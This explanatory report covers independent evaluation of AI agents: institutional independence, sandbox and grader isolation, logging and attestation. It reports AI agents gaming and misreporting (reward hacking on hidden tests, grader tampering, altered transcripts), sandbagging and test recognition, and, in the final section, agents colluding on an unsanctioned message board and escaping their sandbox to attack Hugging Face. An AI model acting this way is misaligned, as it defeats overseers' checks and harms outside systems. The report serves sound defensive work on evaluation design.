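# Independent assessment of AI agents: keeping the evaluator separate from the agent and its developer

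## What it means to keep an evaluator separate from the agent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, files or a browser. Developers, the companies that build agents, sell them to write software, search for information and operate other programs with little supervision. An evaluation is an attempt to find out what an agent can do, or tends to do, before people rely on it. The evaluator is the body that designs, runs or interprets the test, and very often it is also the developer. Independent assessment aims to separate these roles and to keep the agent under test away from the system that produces its score.

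Both developers and outsiders rely on evaluation results. When a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain requests from the public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. When a model lies or does things nobody assigned, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to know whether promised safeguards exist but cannot find out from public information alone.

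Several outside evaluators come up often in this field. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what agents can do on their own and how well developers monitor them. Apollo Research looks for covert behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 agreement under which Apollo examines whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests for misuse, autonomy and weak safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit these two government bodies with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

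### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an outside body wants to measure how often a coding agent succeeds at fixing bugs in existing software. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets the outside body send requests to a hosted copy over the internet.

The outside body starts by choosing the tasks, because whoever chooses them decides what the score measures. Each task gives the agent a software project with a known fault and an instruction to repair it. The UK's AI Security Institute often uses a different format for its own agent tests, which it describes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The agent must find a "flag" somewhere in a target computer system, so that a program can check success automatically.

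The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, here a virtual machine with a copy of the project on it. The harness sits between the model and the sandbox. It is the software that gives the agent its task and tools and records what it does. The AI Security Institute calls much of this scaffolding, meaning a set of tools, a procedure for prompting the model, and error handling that helps the model recover when it gets stuck. The sandbox and harness normally belong to the outside body. But a poorly designed harness makes a strong model look weak, and the developer's staff usually know better than anyone how to get good work out of their model.

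The grader, which can be a program, a person or another AI model, scores the agent's work. A program usually grades software repairs by running tests that the repaired project must pass. For more open-ended work, a large language model is often the grader, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A model grader must itself be checked, and the AI Security Institute calibrates its own against scores from human experts.

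Transcript analysis follows scoring. Somebody reads the record of the agent's messages and commands to see how it got its result, because the same score can result from finding the fault or from altering the tests. This reading is slow. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts.

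The evaluator then writes a report on its methods, results and limits. The last step is deciding whether to put the agent on the market, restrict it or hold it back. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests and fixes that ends when the developer makes that decision. An outside result can inform the decision, but the AI Security Institute considers the science too young for any independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

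### Three separations

An old legal rule says that no one should be the judge in their own case. It applies even to honest judges, because the public cannot see a judge's motives and has to rely on how the process is set up. In a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence said that in AI, the standard practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have a conflict of interest because the same company competes on capability and speed and also decides when its own systems are too risky to release, so its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. They also argue that even with perfect incentives, close-knit teams tend to explain warnings away, and outsiders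 raise doubts that insiders have stopped voicing.

The rule reaches the agent as well. An agent that can rewrite the tests is judging its own case, whoever pays the evaluator.

Technical separation prevents the agent from reaching the grader. In the coding example, the agent can't read or change the hidden tests from inside its sandbox. An evaluator can state this as an isolation guarantee, which is a stated property of the set-up together with the assumptions it depends on, for example that no network route leads from the sandbox to the grading machine.

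Informational separation keeps the test material from the developer. If the tasks leak, the developer may train on them, either deliberately or because they happen to be in a large body of training text. This is called contamination, and it means the agent's score partly measures memory. To prevent it, the evaluator can use a held-out test, which is kept from both the agent and its developer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme of this kind, with evaluations on blind datasets.

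When the developer hosts the copy being tested, the evaluator's tests are hard to keep secret because every task reaches the developer's servers as a prompt. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's privacy especially poorly. Engineers have begun to work on the problem, but there is little public evidence that their methods work at full scale. Google DeepMind researchers write of one project that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", a claim that appears in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). However, the collaboration published only its method and no score for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK institute used five rows of sample data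 and GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model.

Institutional separation keeps the evaluator free from the developer's financial influence and control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on method and interpretation and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests and continue their work over time. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, sets a minimum for evaluators who work inside a developer. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control.

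Any of these separations can fail while the other two hold. A government institute that takes no company money can leave its grading files where the agent can alter them. A charity with a grader the agent can't tamper with can send secret tasks through a service that stores every prompt. An evaluator with a secure sandbox and unseen tasks can still depend on the developer for access to the next model, or sign away the right to publish a bad result.

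On the institutional side, Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that design authority without infrastructure authority never brought more than partial independence. They report a similar division of labour in a 2025 joint test of AI agents by national AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows Kenya running a model; Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues coded their small sample from published documents, and few of the projects resemble a test of a frontier coding agent. The distinction still applies to the coding example, where the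 outside body designs everything but borrows the most important piece of infrastructure from the company it is assessing.

### First, second and third parties

Researchers also classify evaluations by the evaluator's relation to the developer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a Stanford account of a 2025 paper, Longpre and Appel call in-house evaluation first-party, contracted research second-party, and research without a contractual relationship with the provider third-party. They add that there are grey areas all along this spectrum. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses the same scale and lists the benefits of third-party evaluation: a much larger pool of possible evaluators, wider coverage, quick response to new issues, and no conflicts of interest.

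Actual arrangements don't fit neatly on this scale. A researcher with an ordinary account has not negotiated a contract but still works under the provider's terms of service, which may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, as Longpre and Appel point out. Six METR staff have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 under binding agreements, which would make them second-party. Yet Anthropic cannot veto their publications and can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A test based only on whether a contract exists would put the consulting firm Accenture in the same category as METR. Accenture also supplies Anthropic with embedded evaluators, meaning outside staff who work within the developer with access close to an employee's, but it has a separate business relationship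 with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to other firms, as NPR notes.

A broader definition handles such cases better by counting an evaluator as third-party if it is neither the developer nor under the developer's control. Brundage and colleagues use the term in roughly this way, since the third-party audits they propose depend on confidential access that a contract would have to govern. Under this definition, an evaluator that has a contract with the developer can still be a third party, depending on what the contract allows the developer to do.

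### What the developer still controls

An evaluator can avoid the developer only if it can get the model some other way, as it can with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model holds the model, the computers that run it and much of the expertise. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may have no conflict of interest but too little access to judge the risk. The AI Security Institute asks developers for things that no outsider could get on its own, including a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular discussions with the staff who know the model best.

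Developers have their own reasons to take part in third-party assessment. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, mentions confirming safety claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing in-house expertise. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) weighs conflicts of interest against the information and skill that each kind of test requires, and leaves room for the company to develop some tests itself. It also observes that developing a test and conducting it can overlap, so an outside body that runs a developer's own test is less independent than its name on the report suggests.

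A developer that helps an evaluator also gains influence over the evaluation. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies hold the data, logs and models, which lets them largely dictate what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. The time allowed for testing is a simple example. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

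In the coding example, control would typically divide as follows.

| Part | What the outside body decides | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | Which version to request | Which version it serves, with which safeguards, and for how long |
| Task | Content and difficulty | Whether its servers keep a copy of the prompts |
| Sandbox | Design and operation, on its own machines | Little, unless the test moves to the developer's premises |
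| Harness | Tools, prompts and record-keeping | Usage limits, and advice on how to get the best from the model |
| Grader | Hidden tests and scoring rules | Nothing directly, unless the grader is one of its own models |
| Transcript analysis | What to read and how to interpret it | How much of the model's reasoning the service returns; internal logs |
| Report | Draft findings and conclusions | Any redaction right in the contract, and sometimes the timing |
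| Release decision | Nothing beyond advice | The whole decision |

An outside body that tests a hosted copy takes the developer's word that customers will get the same model. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

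Even when evaluators have deeper access, the developer keeps some control over the assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine independence or the appearance of it. Mother Jones reports that under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, the company in many cases approves the individual members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Apollo Research's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which at least lets readers know where information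 is missing.

### Error, capture and tampering

Suppose the outside body reports that the coding agent repaired 80 of 100 faults when it actually repaired 60. The evaluator may have made an honest mistake, such as using hidden tests that were too lenient or tuning its harness on the same tasks it later used for the score. The AI Security Institute recognises that this kind of tuning can inflate results, and keeps its tuning tasks separate from its test tasks. It also writes its methods and a draft report before it receives the model, because tight deadlines leave little time for checking. Honest errors can raise or lower a score, and a second team with more time has a fair chance of finding them.

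Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's choices or conclusions drift towards the interests of those it assesses, whether or not anyone acts in bad faith. In the example, the evaluator might have dropped a family of hard tasks after the developer objected that they were unrealistic, accepted a shorter test period and moved the worst result to an appendix. Each choice can be defended, and none involves lying. Adan and colleagues draw on an account of structural capture in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might put their future access at risk. The direction of the drift depends on the test, because a developer gains from a high score for coding skill but usually from a low one for the ability to mount cyberattacks.

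Capture is hard to prove from any single evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, calls evaluations under the AEF-1 standard captured and lists ties that the standard's employment question misses. Citing METR's own disclosure page, he writes that one evaluator in a November 2026 METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the entry for simultaneous employment read "No". The example shows a gap in the question, and job talks are an obvious motive for leniency, but it does not establish that anyone softened a finding. Showing that would require comparing the choices evaluators make with and without such ties.

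Grader tampering can happen without any person intending it. The agent raises its score by reading or changing the grading instead of doing the repairs, and the evaluator and the developer may both be dismayed to learn of it. A transcript will often show what happened, if somebody reads it. Stricter rules on job offers or a better contract would not have prevented the tampering, because the weakness is in how the evaluator built the test.

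## Keeping the agent away from its own grading

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, could complete on its own. METR got three estimates from the same runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ only in how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

### What cheating does to a score

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon. The time that people need for a task serves as its difficulty. METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Such a curve has roughly this form:

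p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

In these tests, METR (2026) counts it as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. This definition covers more than grader tampering, although both of METR's examples are of that kind. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Many researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

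Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheated attempts as failures. Under that rule, Sol's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose above 270 hours when METR counted those attempts as successes, and was 71 hours when it excluded them, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

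The estimates differ so much because the suite contains few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. When cheated attempts on the longest tasks count as successes, very little in the data pulls the curve down, so h ends up far outside the range the tasks cover.

Each rule also rests on a guess about what Sol could have done honestly. Marking a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that Sol could not do the task, which is wrong whenever it took a shortcut for convenience. Marking it as a success treats finding a flaw in the test as equal to days of engineering. Dropping the attempt assumes that Sol cheated on a roughly random selection of tasks, which is unlikely because shortcuts are most useful where honest work is hardest. To learn what Sol can do, the evaluator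 would have to fix the flaw and run the task again.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because the agent had spoiled the outside test, METR relied partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

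OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier, milder case from METR's test of GPT-5.4. The model's successes at first suggested a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of them came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those exclusions.

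METR's three estimates for Sol show how much the result depends on the counting rule. In its summary, METR doesn't give Sol's cheating rate and reports only that it was higher than that of any public model it had tested with the same harness. The true rate may be higher than METR measured, since reviewers can count only the cheating they notice. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. A rate measured in one test may therefore not hold for the same model elsewhere.

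METR has since changed its tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks should ease the shortage at the top of the range. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. When a person grades the work, an agent has no test file to alter, but it may still mislead the grader, and human grading is slow.

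### Comparing how often models cheat

The security company Gray Swan has published reward hacking rates for many models on the same 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so Gray Swan must have averaged over repeated runs or used a finer score than pass and fail.

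Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but closed models had the two highest rates, so keeping the weights private does not explain the difference. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, but it developed 12 of the 17 tests in its tracker with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

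In June, Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had seen in a public model, and by December a later OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's ranking. OpenAI may have trained its models to cheat less, Gray Swan's scenarios may offer fewer of the openings that OpenAI's models tend to use, or the newer model may cheat in ways that are harder to notice. The published rates are compatible with all three explanations.

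Somebody usually has to decide from a transcript whether the agent cheated or merely found an unexpected solution. An evaluator can avoid much of that judgement by setting tasks that nobody can pass honestly. With the coding agent, the evaluator could alter a test so that it contradicts the written instruction, and tell the agent that the instruction takes priority. An honest agent repairs the fault, fails the test and perhaps reports the contradiction. Any agent that passes has cheated, so a program can measure cheating by counting passes.

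This gives a clear rate, but for an unusual situation. Real projects do contain wrong tests, and some agents may sincerely believe the test is the better guide to what the customer wants. A perceptive agent might also recognize the contradiction as a trap.

### Tests inside the agent's sandbox

How much an agent can tamper with depends first on where the grading takes place. The simplest way to grade the coding agent is to run the project's tests in its sandbox after it finishes. This takes few resources, and the agent can run the tests while it works, as a programmer would.

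When tests run inside the agent's sandbox, a pass shows only that a test program there reported one. To count the pass as a repair, the evaluator has to assume that the agent left alone the tests, the program that runs them, and every file that either of them loads. An agent with full rights over its sandbox can weaken a test, interfere with how the machine reports results, or read the expected outputs and return them without computing anything.

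The agent may be able to cheat without touching the tests. OpenAI warns of environments that contain hidden answer files, or a project history that includes the correct repair. In the coding example, the evaluator knows about each fault because somebody once fixed it, and that fix is still on the disk unless the evaluator removes the later history.

Comparing the test files before and after the run will reveal edits, but not whether the agent read them. Making the files read-only helps only if the agent lacks permission to make them writable. These weaknesses may be tolerable for practice runs and debugging. If a release decision or a published comparison depends on the score, the evaluator should grade the work in a separate environment.

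### A fresh machine with held-out tests

In a safer arrangement, the agent works in its sandbox with any visible tests the project already has. When it stops, the harness copies the changed source files to a fresh machine. The evaluator adds held-out tests there, and a program runs them and records the score.

The evaluator can now guarantee that, during its work, the agent cannot read or change the tests that decide its score. This assumes that the held-out tests were never in the sandbox, that only source files cross to the fresh machine, and that no other route connects the sandbox to that machine.

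The main remaining problem is the agent's own work. Software has to run to be tested, so the agent's code runs on the grading machine beside the hidden tests, where it can do things the agent could not do from its sandbox. Sol's intermediate submissions, for example, brought back information about the tests. An evaluator can reduce this risk by putting the submitted program and the grading program on separate machines that exchange only inputs and outputs, so that the agent's code never shares a disk or memory with the expected answers.

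Feedback also leaks information. Suppose the agent may submit ten times, and after each submission the grader reports a pass or a fail for each of 20 hidden tests. Each report reveals up to 20 bits of information about the tests, so ten reports reveal up to 200. The agent can use this information to fit its program to the tests without repairing the underlying fault. If the grader reports only an overall pass or fail, ten submissions reveal at most ten bits. If it accepts only one submission, the agent learns nothing that it can still use. Restricting feedback makes the assessment less realistic, because programmers normally learn from failed tests.

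A fresh machine does not prevent contamination, which occurs when the agent has already learned the repair during training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping a benchmark's questions, answers or both private. OpenAI prefers private or newly built tasks, and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it.

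Held-out tests can also be too weak. A partial repair will pass without any cheating if it happens to cover the tested cases. The International Network leaves such problems of agent testing, including how to configure the sandbox, to more specialised guidance, such as a 2025 paper on agent benchmarks by Zhu and colleagues.

### Closing the network and removing credentials

An agent with a web connection can look up the published fix. OpenAI counts answers found by browsing during a test as contamination, just like answers in the training data. A connection also lets an agent act on machines unrelated to the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. So besides using a separate grading machine, the evaluator can block all outgoing traffic from the sandbox and remove passwords, access keys and login tokens.

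A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the evaluation needs some connection to them. The evaluator can keep that connection in the harness, outside the sandbox. The harness sends a prompt to the model, receives a command and passes it into the sandbox. The sandbox has no route to the internet and holds no key to the model service.

The sandbox limits the agent to what the evaluator put in it and what the agent remembers from training, but only if the evaluator knows every way in or out. In practice, sandboxes often keep a few links open, for example to a software package repository, a service that looks up internet addresses or a disk shared by several machines. Each link can carry information in or out. Old configuration files and copied machine images may also contain forgotten access keys.

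Attackers also target evaluators. According to METR's *Updates* page, attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a model service. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. An evaluator that tests unreleased models may hold more valuable keys, which should be kept well away from the sandbox.

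Closing the network probably would not have stopped either of the cheats METR described for Sol, because the hidden tests and the hidden source code appear to have been part of the test environment. A closed network keeps the agent from getting outside help or damaging outside systems, but the agent's code still runs on the grading machine, and any answers the evaluator left in the sandbox remain there.

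Isolation also changes the task. Programmers read documentation and install packages, and an agent that can do neither may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. The evaluator can supply frozen copies of the documentation and packages, dated before anyone published the repair. If this is impractical, the evaluator should report that the score applies only to offline work. OpenAI argues more generally that a test understates an agent's capability when the agent lacks tools that a capable user would give it.

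### Outside logs and a second grader

The log is the only record of how the agent reached its score, and if it is kept in the sandbox, an agent that cheats can delete the evidence. METR mentions incidents reported by OpenAI, including attempts by a model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat observability tools, the software that records and displays what agents do, as security-critical infrastructure.

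The strongest of the four arrangements adds a log and a second round of grading to the closed sandbox and the separate grading machine. The harness writes every prompt, command and output to an append-only store outside the sandbox before it returns the output to the agent. A second party then receives the saved work, the tests and a copy of the machine image, and regrades a random sample of the work.

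A small sample can reveal a lot if the tampering was widespread. Suppose again that the outside body reported 80 repairs out of 100 when only 60 were genuine, so that 20 of the 80 are false. The second party draws 10 of the 80 at random. If it can recognise a false repair when it sees one, its chance of drawing at least one is

1 − C(60,10) / C(80,10) ≈ 0.95

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If only two of the 80 repairs are false, the chance falls to about 24%. Checks of this size can expose a badly inflated score but will usually miss rare tampering.

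The guarantee is therefore that the agent cannot alter the record of its commands and that a large error in the score will probably be found. This assumes that the log captures everything relevant, that nobody can influence which items go into the sample, and that the second party does not repeat the evaluator's mistakes. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If both parties use the same hidden tests, a program that wrongly passes them the first time will pass again, and the two parties will agree on a false score. The second party needs some tests of its own or people to read the transcripts, like the reviewers who halved the estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon.

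Grading saved work again is easier than running the agent again. A model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same agent can end differently even if nobody has tampered with either. Repeating a run also requires the developer to keep the old version of the model available. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after changing its task suite and moving its tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluations. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which is some evidence that the earlier results did not depend heavily on one piece of software. METR left out 19 older models, in some cases because they were no longer publicly available.

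When both parties use Inspect, the second can run the same code as the first, so checking takes less work, but a fault in the framework can affect both. Both parties still have to decide where to put the tests, logs and credentials.

The developer's software can also be part of the test. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding harness, because users are likely to work with the same interface. This is sensible for measuring what the model can do. But if Codex keeps the only record of the run, the evaluator relies on the developer's software for its evidence, so it would do better to keep its own record outside Codex.

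### Attestation: showing which model took the test

Even a perfect sandbox can't show that the hosted model under test is the one customers get. The evaluator can use attestation, which is cryptographic or hardware-backed proof of which software or model ran, instead of relying only on the developer's word.

One form uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. In practice, any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A test would go roughly as follows.

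1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
2. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the weights, runs the tests and releases only the score. Both inspect the program and compute its hash.
3. The developer starts the program in the protected environment, and the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded.
4. The evaluator sends a random number. The processor signs this number together with the program's hash, using a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. Because the number is new each time, the developer cannot replay an old answer.
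5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against that of the agreed program. It then encrypts its tests so that only this running program can open them.
6. The program confirms that the weights match the published hash and runs the tests. It signs a statement that contains the hash of the weights, a hash of the tests and the score.

If everything works, the developer does not see the tests and the evaluator does not see the weights. But the signed statement covers only the copy that took the test. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would have to run its public service in a similar way and attach signed statements with the same hash to its answers, or at least to a sample outsiders can choose. The statements should also cover safeguards, hidden instructions and reasoning settings, because the same weights can behave very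 differently when these change.

Another form, a proof of inference, replaces the special hardware with mathematics. The developer publishes a commitment C to the weights W, which works much like the hash above. When it returns an answer y to a prompt x, it adds a proof that it knows weights for which

commit(W) = C and f(W, x) = y

where f stands for running the model. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the proof has to cover the random choices as well. In a zero-knowledge proof, the evaluator can check that both equations hold without learning anything else about W. But the developer has to know the prompt in order to compute the proof, so this method on its own protects the weights and leaves the tests exposed.

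The main obstacle to proofs of inference is the amount of computation they need. Producing a proof takes many times as much computation as running the model, and an agent may call the model hundreds of times during one task. A developer could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of answers but, like any sample, it could miss rare substitutions.

Protected hardware adds much less computing work, but it requires more trust. The evaluator has to rely on the manufacturer, the certificates and its own reading of the agreed program, and has to assume that the developer cannot break into the processor. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, in several cases with physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it owns its data centre. Large models run on many processors, and the attestation must cover all of them. The 2024 demonstration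 with GPT-2 was on a much smaller scale.

Attestation also doesn't verify the quality of the test. If the agreed program lets the agent read the hidden answers, the result will be a properly signed but false score.

### When the agent recognises the test

Isolation restricts what the agent can reach, but the agent still has to receive the task, and the task alone may be enough for it to work out that it is being tested. It can then behave differently than it would at work. Guarantees about files and networks cannot prevent this, and neither can attestation, since the same weights can produce both behaviors. Strict isolation may even make the test easier to recognize, because few real workplaces have no network, no passwords and no colleagues.

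The effect on the result depends on the purpose of the test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, an agent might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of honesty or obedience, it might behave better than usual. In both cases, the log would be complete and the agent would not have tampered with the grader.

OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in GPT-5.5. Apollo suggested to the model that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. Apollo then read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether its aims match its developer's. It found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples with the threat and in none of the comparison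 samples without it.

The good answers are evidence against sandbagging in that experiment. They are weaker evidence of how an unsuspecting model would behave, because the scenario made the model suspicious about half the time. Apollo could discover this only because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer. OpenAI warns in the model's documentation that Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or may recognise them without saying so. METR, which also had access to Sol's raw reasoning, observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. The two organisations ran different tests, so their findings may both be right, but METR's observation makes it harder to take the lower count as good news.

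METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring and outside tests could catch this behaviour, they would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. It gave OpenAI credit for not training the model's reasoning to look harmless, which would have pushed the model to hide its intentions. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This possibility makes a low rate of cheating hard to interpret. The 0.8% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra could mean that the model is honest or that it recognises the test scenarios, and nothing published so far shows which.

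Tests that resemble ordinary use more closely may help, because they contain fewer signs that they are tests. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, it takes real conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new model respond in place of the earlier one. Transformer reports that on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of cases. OpenAI described this rate as low in absolute terms but higher than for earlier models.

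An outside evaluator can't easily use this method, because the developer holds the conversations. METR similarly considers it impossible to check whether models are learning to evade monitoring in a traditional evaluation before release, and says that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

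## Evaluations in 2026 in which agents reached real systems

In the first seven months of 2026, agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI attacked the computers of real organisations during tests of their hacking skill. Evaluators often run such tests without the filters that stop the public version of a model from helping with hacking, to measure the most the model can do. Safety then depends largely on the sandbox. The published accounts are the best available evidence on how isolation fails in practice, but most come from the organisations whose isolation failed.

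### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other companies and researchers download. In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on its own research computers, with agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to turn that weakness into a working attack, then retrieve a flag to prove that the attack had worked.

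OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox to keep it away from the internet and from the other agents. But agents need to install software as they work, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a package repository, an internal store of software that many of them shared. The repository was not designed to keep its users apart.

Agents noticed traces of other agents there and began to leave messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

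Agents also found a previously unknown flaw in the repository's software and used it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, they then ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents on the message board had an impossible task, because ExploitGym's developers had unknowingly included programs whose weakness nobody can use for the required attack. Within hours, agents worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without attacking anything. But they believed the grader would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the next days looking for ways to fool the grader, alter their transcripts or replace the target program with an easier one.

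Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the three researchers know, OpenAI had never built the transcript check that the agents were trying to defeat.

OpenAI writes that the agents were instead looking for solutions online. The METR and Redwood explanation fits the order of events better, since an agent that can already produce any flag has little use for an answer key. Some agents may still have looked for solutions. If the grader was the main target, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive, but checking beforehand that every task could be solved might have.

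In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had also altered the record so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. All the examples they saw were small, but an investigator with only the transcript cannot easily find such changes.

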